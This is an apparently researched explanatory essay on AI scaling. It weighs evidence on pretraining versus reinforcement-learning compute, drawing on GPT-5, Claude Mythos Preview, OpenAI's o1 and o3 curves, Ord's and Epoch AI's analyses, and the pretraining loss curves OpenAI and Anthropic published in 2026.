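GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, the first such decrease in the GPT series. The blog post *GPT-5* describes how opinion in Washington quickly shifted towards the view that the model was a failure and that AGI was no longer a worry. Its author disagreed, and ranked GPT-5's reasoning versions as the best models of their kind at the time.

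Long-standing sceptics saw the episode as confirmation of their view. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that more data and compute will not produce general intelligence, and that researchers should build explicit models of the world and combine neural networks with symbolic rules. In his March 2026 post *Expensive new evidence that scaling is not all you need*, he describes the large models of Meta and xAI as two colossally expensive experiments that failed. He points out that Meta's latest model was good but not great, and that Elon Musk had admitted xAI was "not built right first time around".

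According to Transformer, Yann LeCun objects that language models learn to predict every token, important or not. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, compresses what it observes into an abstract description that leaves out unneeded detail. A second part of the system would act in the world and learn from the consequences.

Ilya Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, takes a milder position. He calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Now that the scale is so big, he thinks it is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". In *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker cites further evidence: small models have overtaken older models many times their size.

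Many newer, smaller models have matched or beaten older, larger ones. Google said that its mid-sized Gemini 1.5 Pro performed about as well as the larger Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and Anthropic said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat Claude 3 Opus on a number of benchmarks. These cases show that methods improved quickly, which matters when predicting a model's ability from its compute alone. But they don't show that size has stopped helping, because the smaller model is also the newer one. If a better method lowers the whole loss curve, as Hestness and colleagues found, a new small model can beat an old large one while a new large model beats both.

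A fairer test compares models of different sizes from the same period. *How to update if pre-training is dead* suggests comparing GPT-4.5 with Kimi K2, a Chinese non-reasoning model from the same year, and puts K2's pretraining compute at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 100 to 200 times less than GPT-4.5's. This comparison is still imperfect because the two companies used different methods. The same problem weakens Marcus's examples, since xAI and Meta may have used their compute less well than their rivals did. Andrew Lohn, who had earlier helped calculate when training would become unaffordable, told Transformer that xAI had tried to "brute force their way to a result" with Grok 4, explaining that "Algorithms are hard, and money is costly, but easy."

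The sceptics' claims also imply different things about the next large model. If Marcus is right that these were failures of scaling itself, another expensive increase in size should disappoint too. LeCun and Sutskever say that scale will not be enough to reach human-level ability, which is compatible with scaling producing several more large improvements.

### Why OpenAI might train a smaller model anyway

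Epoch AI's main explanation for the drop in training compute is that OpenAI had found post-training cheaper to scale than pretraining. Developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training, which covers all training after pretraining. Around September 2024, new reinforcement-learning methods for reasoning made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a laboratory that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could reach the same performance with $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate that varies with the benchmark.

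In the original budget, tripling pretraining would cost another $400 million and tripling post-training another $4 million. If the gains were similar, a company would choose to triple post-training even if pretraining worked as well as ever. GPT-5's smaller training run is therefore poor evidence that the returns to larger pretraining runs had ended.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments, training tasks and time. It was also under pressure from competitors. Josh You of Epoch AI believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at programming than Anthropic's much smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for experiments and training in 2024 and projects $9 billion for 2025, so OpenAI had not run short of money for research.

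If this explanation is right, the shift should end when post-training compute catches up with pretraining compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from a hundredth of pretraining compute to the same level in eight months, and tripling it would then cost about as much as tripling pretraining compute. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected that this growth could not last much longer than a year, and that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

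The second explanation in most accounts is a shortage of chips. You estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which GPT-5 would have needed to continue the old pattern, would have occupied around half of them for three months. OpenAI also needed chips to serve customers and to run experiments, which took most of its compute in 2024 according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. The shortage explains why GPT-5 was not 100 times larger than GPT-4, but not why OpenAI used less compute for it than for GPT-4.5, since the company already had enough chips for a run the size of GPT-4.5's.

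The shortage also depended partly on what companies were willing to pay. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025. If chips were the constraint, larger runs should follow as new data centres open. Josh You expected the first pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 2027.

If SemiAnalysis was right about Claude 3.5 Opus, the cost of serving large models would instead lead companies to keep training them but use them only internally, to train smaller ones. According to the post on Llama 3, this would change as reasoning models became common. Customers pay for every token of a long chain of thought, so a larger model that needs fewer tokens per answer eventually becomes cheaper to run.

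### Claude Mythos Preview and the return to larger models

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, describes it as larger than the company's Opus models and five times as expensive per token. Anthropic decided against a general release because of the model's "large increase in capabilities", and gave it to a limited set of partners to help defend computer systems.

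Anthropic measures its models with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and adds some benchmarks of its own. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates scores of about 153 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview from the company's graph. At the previous rate of 15.7 points a year, an eight-point gain would have taken six months, but this one took two. The new rate depends heavily on the starting point. Anthropic estimates 28.8 points a year if the trend changes at Opus 4.5 and 67.4 if it changes at Opus 4.6, though the higher figure is based on very few models.

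Claude Opus 4.7 is the most useful comparison. Anthropic released it nine days after announcing Mythos Preview and conceded that it was the weaker model, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports. Opus 4.7's score returned to the older trend. The two models come from the same company and month, and the larger one is clearly ahead, as one would expect if size still helps. However, Anthropic may have trained them differently in other ways too, so this is not a controlled experiment.

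The prediction about cost was also fairly accurate. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, Mythos Preview, the larger model, scored 86.9 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 83.7 per cent. Mythos Preview used 4.9 times fewer tokens at five times the price per token, so the two cost about the same to run. A company that already sells long chains of thought may therefore pay no more to serve a much larger model, at least on tasks like this one.

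Anthropic has published neither the parameter count nor the training compute of Mythos Preview, according to the blog claudefa.st. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI-safety researcher, has suggested about 10²⁷ FLOP based on Anthropic's total computing power, but calls this speculation. Anthropic credits the gains it can identify to human research and keeps the details secret. Much of the improvement could therefore come from the model's larger size, from a new method that made the larger size worth training, or from a method that would have helped a smaller model just as much. Nobody outside the company can use Mythos Preview to calculate the improvement per order of magnitude of compute.

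Marcus answered that Mythos Preview was "tuned to particular things" and no better at biology than its predecessor. He is right that it is not AGI, and thezvi agrees. But Marcus argued in March that large investments in scale had failed, and a larger model that raised a broad index by half a year's progress is evidence against that. LeCun's claim about human-level AI and Sutskever's expectation that further progress will depend on new research remain untested. Anthropic's account of the model even fits Sutskever's description of research done with big computers.

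The dated forecasts are harder to score. Grok 4's training run, the largest on Epoch AI's list, used less than 10²⁷ FLOP. If Greenblatt's guess is right and most of Mythos Preview's compute went into pretraining, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP happened before 2027, earlier than You's forecast. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, but without a figure for its training compute, there is no way to check Epoch AI's prediction that GPT-6 would use more than GPT-4.5.

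OpenAI took more than a year to return to GPT-4.5's level of pretraining. When it launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the previous two years "surprisingly slow", according to Natural 20's *the last two years have been surprisingly slow* (2026). The loss figures OpenAI published later that year put GPT-5.5 close to GPT-4.5 and show little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. If so, the rapid gains of those years are not evidence either way about what larger pretraining runs can do.

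## o1 and o3: more compute for reinforcement learning and for each answer

OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and released its successor, o3, in April 2025. OpenAI used the extra compute for longer reinforcement learning after pretraining and for a chain of thought that the model writes before each answer. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. This is SemiAnalysis' claim, not OpenAI's, but it fits the small change in OpenAI's published loss figures between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

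### Training on problems that a computer can check

Reasoning training needs a pretrained model and a collection of problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result or programming tasks with tests. OpenAI has not published its procedure in detail, but Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe theirs. They first trained a model on worked examples of reasoning, then repeated these steps thousands of times:

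1. The model writes 16 attempts at each of 48 problems. An attempt has up to 12,288 tokens of working, which is the chain of thought, and up to 2,048 tokens of solution.
2. A program ignores the working and checks the final answer. A correct attempt earns +1 and a wrong one −1.
3. The computer subtracts the average reward for that problem from the reward of each attempt.
4. It adjusts the parameters so that the tokens of above-average attempts become more probable and those of below-average attempts less probable.

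Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts at a problem are correct. The average reward is −0.5, so each correct attempt counts as +1.5 and each wrong one as −0.5. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every attempt counts as zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Training therefore needs problems that the model, at its current ability, solves on some attempts and fails on others. The researchers dropped a problem for good once the model solved it at least 90 per cent of the time.

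Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever reasoning tends to come before a correct answer, so nobody has to write or grade the reasoning itself. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 learned in this way to correct its mistakes, break difficult steps into simpler ones and try another approach when the current one fails.

This kind of training takes a lot of computing power for what the model learns from it. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) counts eight operations per parameter for every token, two to write it and six to learn from it. Khatri and colleagues mostly used a model with 8 billion parameters. At that rate, one adjustment to their model based on 768 full-length attempts would take about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, more than all of AlexNet's training, and the model would have only 768 verdicts of right or wrong to learn from. In pretraining,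 by contrast, the model's prediction of every token in the text is tested separately.

### How a model uses more compute on one answer

A language model performs a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can work longer on a hard problem only by writing more tokens. Each new token depends on the earlier ones, so the model can use intermediate results it has written down. ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of visual puzzles, found that o1 took 70 hours on 400 puzzles, 140 times as long as the 30 minutes GPT-4o took.

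A developer can also have a model attempt each problem many times and choose among the answers. OpenAI tested this on AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74 per cent of the 2024 problems. Taking the most common answer out of 64 attempts raised this to 83 per cent, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93 per cent. GPT-4o gained fewer percentage points from 64 attempts, going from 9 to 13 per cent, because taking the most common answer helps only when that answer is correct. Extra inference compute raised the score more after reinforcement learning had made the model better at each attempt.

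Choosing among a model's answers is often harder than generating them. A version of o1 with further training in programming attempted the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants may submit 50 programs per problem. It scored 213 points when OpenAI's system selected the 50 submissions and would have averaged 156 if they had been chosen at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. The model could write better programs than those selected but could not reliably identify them.

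### The curves for o1 and o3

OpenAI published two graphs with o1, one plotting accuracy on AIME against training compute and the other against inference compute. With compute on a logarithmic scale, the points in both lie close to a straight line. Toby Ord estimates from the graphs, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, that a hundredfold increase in training compute raised accuracy from about 33 to 66 per cent, and that the same increase in inference compute raised it from about 20 to 80 per cent. Each tenfold increase therefore added about 16 percentage points for training compute and 30 for inference compute. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that such graphs can look like steady, affordable progress when the cost is growing exponentially.

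When OpenAI launched o3, it showed a graph that continued the training curve. Accuracy on another version of AIME rose from about 26 per cent for the earliest version of o1 to 88 per cent for the finished o3 as training compute grew by four orders of magnitude, which is again about 16 points per factor of ten. The trend held through the last factor of ten, from the finished o1 to o3.

"Ten times the training compute" almost certainly refers to reinforcement learning alone. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* points out that the earliest version of o1 on the graph used 10,000 times less compute than o3 and still solved about a quarter of the problems. A model trained with so little compute in total would solve hardly any. The step from o1 to o3 could therefore have added very little to the total training compute.

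OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes of the original graphs, and a later version gives only relative values, so outsiders can't tell how many operations o1's training took. Nor can they compare the dollar cost of a tenfold increase in compute on one graph with that of a tenfold increase on the other. A reader commenting on *o1 a technical primer* points out that a company can spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training, but nothing close to that on each answer. The graphs also leave out the experiments needed to find good problems and rewards, which may have cost more than the final run.

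The training graph also doesn't show how long the answers were at each point, and this gap matters more for the causal question. If the model wrote longer chains of thought as training went on, some of the gain that appears to come from training compute really came from inference compute.

AIME is also nearly ideal for this method, since every answer is a number that a program can check. On the broader MMLU exam, o1 led GPT-4o by only 3 or 4 points. People comparing answers preferred an early version of o1 for programming and data analysis but not for some language tasks. The gain of sixteen points per tenfold increase in compute is for contest mathematics, and these results suggest that other subjects gained much less.

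### A larger and more open experiment

Khatri and colleagues, most of whom had worked on the project at Meta, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on finding out how reinforcement learning scales. They held back 1,000 mathematics problems from a set of about 53,000, trained on the rest, and regularly measured the model's pass rate on the 1,000. They then fitted

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

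where C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, R is the pass rate after that much training and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the rise is. This is another sigmoid, so the pass rate levels off as it approaches A.

To test the formula, they fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with the 8-billion-parameter model, leaving out the first 1,500, and then let the run continue to 100,000. The later results stayed close to the predicted curve, which had a ceiling of 64.5 per cent. A power law with a ceiling, the kind of formula that works for pretraining, was fitted to the same data and predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem, although the pass rate was levelling off near 65 per cent. For a larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, the sigmoid fitted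 to 16,000 GPU-hours also predicted the results up to 45,000.

This is careful work, but it extrapolates over a factor of only two or three in compute, whereas OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss over a factor of 10,000. The whole run after the first 1,500 GPU-hours covers less than two orders of magnitude. There is still no published evidence that anyone can forecast the result of a reinforcement-learning run from a run a thousand times smaller.

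The fitted curve also implies much smaller gains from additional compute than OpenAI's graphs do. In the long training run, B was 1.70, which means the model has made 2 per cent of its total gain at a tenth of C_mid, 50 per cent at C_mid and 98 per cent at ten times C_mid. Nearly all the improvement comes within those two orders of magnitude, and another tenfold increase adds almost nothing.

OpenAI's curve rose steadily over four orders of magnitude of compute. It probably differs from the curve Khatri and colleagues found because they kept the model and the problems fixed, so more compute meant going over the same problems again. OpenAI could change both the model and the problems between o1 and o3.

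Changes to the method moved the ceiling considerably. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52 to 61 per cent in one set of trials. Allowing longer chains of thought slowed progress at first but led to a higher ceiling. Scout, the larger model, overtook the smaller one using a sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute. A curve that has flattened is therefore evidence only about the combination of model, problems and method that produced it. A method that leads when compute is limited can also fall behind when there is more of it, so a laboratory that compares methods only in short trials may choose the wrong one.

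The pass rate on held-out problems can also be misleading. When the researchers used fewer problems per adjustment, the model kept improving on held-out problems from the same collection but soon stopped improving on other tests.

### How reinforcement learning depends on pretraining

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied pretraining and reinforcement learning together, using chess because it takes little compute and a program can check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then applied reinforcement learning on puzzles, rewarding a model only if it found every move of the solution.

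Models with a lower pretraining loss did better after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and models pretrained on more games also improved faster during it. A language model with a billion parameters showed the same pattern in mathematics. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* reports that lowering the pretraining loss of that commercial programming model improved its performance after reinforcement learning. Compute for pretraining and compute for reinforcement learning are complements, so we can't assume that reinforcement learning would have produced the gains from o1 to o3 with any pretrained model.

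The chess experiments also bear on whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. This training consistently raised the chance of solving a puzzle in a single attempt. In the larger models, it hardly changed the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would succeed, and sometimes lowered it slightly. These results suggest a gain in reliability, but on hard puzzles, training also brought out correct moves that the model had almost never chosen before, along with some wrong ones.

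Most of these runs were too short to show a ceiling, and Shen and colleagues fitted straight lines against the logarithm of compute. They note that a sigmoid looks straight in the middle, and that nobody can reliably locate its ceiling until a run gets close. The same applies to OpenAI's graphs.

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that, in reinforcement learning outside language models, the best model size and training settings follow power laws in compute. Developers can use these laws to set up a larger run, but not to predict how much it will improve performance.

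### Ord's case that the returns are poor

Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in November 2025 that reinforcement learning turns compute into ability very inefficiently. Accuracy in OpenAI's graphs rises half as fast with training compute as with inference compute, so the same gain takes twice as many orders of magnitude of training compute.

| Gain on AIME | Increase in inference compute | Increase in reinforcement-learning compute |
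|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 3-fold | 10-fold |
| 30 points | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 60 points (20% to 80%) | 100-fold | 10,000-fold |

He checks this against a comparison of o1 and o3 at different answer lengths. If ten times as much reinforcement learning has the same effect as three times as much inference, o1 should need about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score, and it does. He finds the same threefold difference between o3 and GPT-5, but this check is weaker because it assumes that GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3.

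Ord also argues that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes only when the model writes longer answers. He compares Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably built from it. When both models wrote answers of equal length, the reasoning model was only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from its ability to make good use of chains of thought about 30 times longer. The extra training may have added just 1 per cent to the cost of the model, but every answer that uses these longer chains of thought costs 30 times as much.

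He then asks how much more reinforcement learning would match the jump from one GPT model to the next, which took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Drawing on two earlier studies, one of them Jones's work on Hex, he estimates that this jump is worth roughly 1,000 times more inference compute. He doubles the orders of magnitude to get the equivalent increase in reinforcement learning, which is a millionfold. To do that from the level of Grok 4, xAI would have to replace each of the 200,000 GPUs in its data centre with five data centres of the same size.

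Ord's estimate of a million-fold increase is very sensitive to its inputs. In Hex, ten times more training replaced about 15 times more search, so 100 times more training would replace about 225 times more. With that input, Ord's rule gives an increase of about 50,000-fold, which is 20 times smaller than his estimate but still far beyond any budget. The rule itself is based on a few points read off OpenAI's graphs.

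### Does the cost of long answers last?

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) is the fullest reply. It accepts that more inference is often the cheaper way to improve on a task a model can already do with enough inference, and that reinforcement learning lets models do new tasks largely by making longer outputs useful. But the older model could not do some of those tasks with an answer of any length, so reinforcement learning does more than let a model write longer answers.

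Epoch AI's main objection is that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, the small reasoning model o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Developers cut costs by training small models on the reasoning of large ones, teaching models to reason more concisely and running them on cheaper chips. At these rates, falling costs would cancel the thirtyfold increase in Ord's example in one and a half to two years.

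*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also found that the price of a given benchmark score had fallen remarkably fast. But much of the progress at the top came from more expensive models, so someone who wants the best available may pay more. Epoch AI (*Is a compute crunch coming*) expects a shortage of computing power to push up the price of access to frontier models, even as cheap models catch up with today's best. It also concedes that small models trained on the output of larger ones tend to be brittle, that benchmarks may overstate their ability, and that a model can probably become too small to work well as an agent.

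Falling prices address Ord's worry about lasting costs, but they don't show that reinforcement learning gives a better return on each tenfold increase in compute. Epoch AI replies that the data on this return are thin and that a better training method can make the curve much steeper. Khatri and colleagues' method had more than twice the slope of an earlier standard method. If OpenAI's slope doubled, Ord's 10,000-fold increase would shrink to 100-fold. However, Khatri and colleagues worked at a much smaller scale than OpenAI, and a steeper slope from a better method is a gain from research that more compute alone would not have produced.

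Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates the cost of longer answers that complete larger tasks from the cost of longer answers that do the same task better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programmer costs $100 an hour and a model completes a one-hour task for $5. If its successor completes an eight-hour task for $40, spending per task has risen eightfold but is still 5 per cent of the human cost, so a company could repeat that improvement many times. If the successor instead spends $50 to do the one-hour task more reliably, it costs half as much as the programmer, and another tenfold increase would make it five times as expensive.

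Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the repeatable kind, with exceptions such as the systems that won gold medals in mathematics. This is a judgement, and the accompanying graphs use made-up data. The distinction is still sound, and it weakens any argument that treats more tokens per task as a higher price for the same work.

### Cheap at first, expensive later

Compute for reinforcement learning could grow so quickly because it started from almost nothing. The table sets pretraining compute at 100 and increases reinforcement learning compute tenfold in each row.

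| Cost of reinforcement learning | Total training cost | Share of total | Increase in total from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100.1 | 0.1% | – |
| 1 | 101 | 1% | 1.01-fold |
| 10 | 110 | 9% | 1.09-fold |
| 100 | 200 | 50% | 1.8-fold |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 91% | 5.5-fold |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 99% | 9.2-fold |

If each row of the table adds 16 points on a test, the first three rows after the top one add 48 points and only double the total budget, while the next row adds 16 points and multiplies the budget by 5.5. The return on the total budget therefore falls sharply even though the return on reinforcement-learning compute stays constant. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described the low-spending end of this table when he wrote that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains.

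Reinforcement learning compute grew tenfold in the four months from o1 to o3, a rate of three orders of magnitude a year. That pace cannot last, because once reinforcement learning is a large part of total training compute, it cannot outgrow the total for long. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the total was growing about fourfold a year, or 0.6 orders of magnitude. Even if each tenfold increase kept adding 16 points, yearly progress would fall from 48 points to about 10, so extrapolating from the first year of reasoning models by date would greatly overestimate later progress.

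Developers may also run short of suitable training problems before they run short of chips. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that good problems are hard to find or generate in sufficient variety, and that nobody knew how well training on mathematics and code would carry over to subjects without clear answers. It also allowed that progress could stay fast after growth in compute slows, if new data and methods produced most of the early gains.

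Early reasoning models are estimated to have used far less compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used 3.75 per cent as much for reinforcement learning on R1-Zero as for its pretraining. Epoch AI estimates 20 per cent for the closely related R1, which is about as good as o1. Outside figures therefore differ about fivefold even for a developer that publishes a great deal. For Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, the figure was below 1 per cent. In July 2025, xAI showed a chart suggesting that reinforcement learning for Grok 4 had taken about as much compute as pretraining.

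The clearest disclosure from 2026 is *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), by Cursor, a smaller company that makes a programming tool. Cursor says that it scaled reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same pretrained model, and that post-training took more compute than pretraining had. Cursor may have started from a base model pretrained with little compute, so this doesn't show whether the largest developers have reached the same point. Ord thought in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to parity between post-training and pretraining compute, and that they could inexpensively scale reinforcement learning by another one or two factors of ten.

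Reinforcement learning can cost more than pretraining even when both use the same number of operations. Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning uses 5 to 20 per cent of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining, because the model spends much of the time writing attempts. At the midpoints of those ranges, a developer that splits its operations evenly between the two would spend two-thirds of its chip time on reinforcement learning.

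Half is not necessarily the right share for reinforcement learning. In the chess experiments, the best share for the model with 20 million parameters rose from 5 to 32 per cent as the total budget grew, since a weak pretrained model gained little from more practice. Once the cheap tenfold increases in reinforcement learning are used up, a developer has to weigh each further increase against a larger pretraining run. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, expected this. Transformer quotes him as writing that pretraining was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up to log-linear returns". The growth of both then depends on the total budget. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates in November 2026 that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

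## The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models from GPT-3.5 onwards, and Anthropic replied on 4 December with a curve for Claude. Until then, outsiders had to guess from prices, rumours and benchmark scores whether larger pretraining runs still worked. Loss is still falling at both companies, which partly answers that question. But both curves plot loss against date instead of compute, so they don't show how much a tenfold increase in compute reduces loss.

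### OpenAI's measurements

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the loss of each base model (the network after pretraining) on code from the company's codebase. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes this code as a fixed snapshot that OpenAI held out of training. The losses use natural logarithms, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, so the exponential of the loss is the perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model just as uncertain.

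| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful chain-of-thought reasoning |
| A model he does not name | about 0.76 | 2.1 | New results on open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

Pachocki also links losses below 0.8 to transformative abilities in cybersecurity. The mathematical results are his most striking example. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and he says it began getting groundbreaking answers once it switched to the model with a loss of 0.76. He expects more transformative abilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70, and thinks AI could conceivably produce a similar burst of discoveries about pretraining as soon as 2027.

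A loss of 0.69 is one bit per token, as if the model had narrowed each token of code to two equally likely candidates. There is no apparent reason to expect a threshold in ability at this round number. Pachocki extrapolated the range from recent progress.

Microsoft then measured its own MAI-2 Base on the same code, with OpenAI's permission, and reported a loss of 0.819. According to thezvi, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, placed it in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

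### Why loss fell so fast in 2026

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, which cover 13 models. They left out an unreleased internal model. On their fit, loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

A straight line fits the first period poorly. Loss dropped by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, released in March 2023, and then hardly changed for almost three years, except in GPT-4.5. SemiAnalysis' claim that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series share GPT-4o's pretrained network would explain much of this plateau, because several of the points would come from the same network. If so, the factor of seven compares 2026 with a period in which OpenAI released few new pretrained models.

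The forecast depends heavily on which rate is used. At the 2026 rate, OpenAI would get from 0.76 to 0.69 in about five months. At the earlier rate, it would take just over three years. At the average rate over the whole record, a fall of 0.23 in roughly four years, it would take about 14 months.

Pachocki attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to automation, although AI had contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a similar explanation and criticises the METR analysis for leaving it out. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem, around March 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and use computing capacity that had grown in the meantime. gw does not claim that this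 is definitely true, only that any other explanation would have to be better.

If the post is right, the 2026 rate is partly due to OpenAI working through a backlog of stored improvements, and it should slow once the backlog runs out. A faster rate caused by AI doing research could last longer. Until the backlog runs out, the loss curve looks the same in either case.

A rough calculation suggests that compute alone did not cause the fall. GPT-4o has a loss of 0.904 and GPT-4.5 a loss of 0.876, and Epoch AI's estimates imply that GPT-4.5 took about ten times as much training compute. If each further tenfold increase in compute also lowered the loss by 0.028, getting from 0.876 to 0.76 would take 4.1 orders of magnitude, or 14,000 times GPT-4.5's compute. No company could have used that much compute by 2026, and the fall would require even more if loss followed a power law.

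The estimates behind this calculation have wide ranges. If GPT-4.5 took only five times GPT-4o's compute, the answer falls to about 800-fold. If it took twice as much, the smallest step the ranges allow, the answer falls to about 18-fold, which a very large run might have come close to. GPT-4.5 may also have been an inefficient run, in which case its small gain understates what compute can do. Still, better methods and data most likely account for much of the improvement. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would make such guesswork unnecessary.

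### Equal losses and very different scores

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but the loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes later. Pachocki lists the same weakness and notes that chain-of-thought reasoning drastically increases what a model can do without lowering its loss.

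Kaplan compares losses with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a guide to the method, explains that the index uses item response theory, which places each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty on one scale. The further a model's ability exceeds a benchmark's difficulty, the higher its expected score. A statistical fit finds the values that best reproduce the known results, so a model doesn't need a score on every benchmark. The scale has no natural zero, and it is unknown whether ten points near the bottom represent the same improvement as ten near the top.

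The table gives Kaplan's figures as the Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports them.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three | 140 |

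According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' loss curves but not their heights.

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss stayed almost the same, so a forecaster who had only OpenAI's losses would have missed nearly all the progress of those months. Epoch AI's public index supports the size of the later step, from o1 to o3. It gives the two models scores of 142.7 and 147.1, compared with 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version.

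However, these cases can't show that loss is unimportant. If o1 and o3 use GPT-4o's pretrained network, their losses are equal because loss measures that network, which OpenAI did not change. The same probably applies to Claude 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. In effect, both groups test later training with pretraining held fixed, and they show that later training can add a lot.

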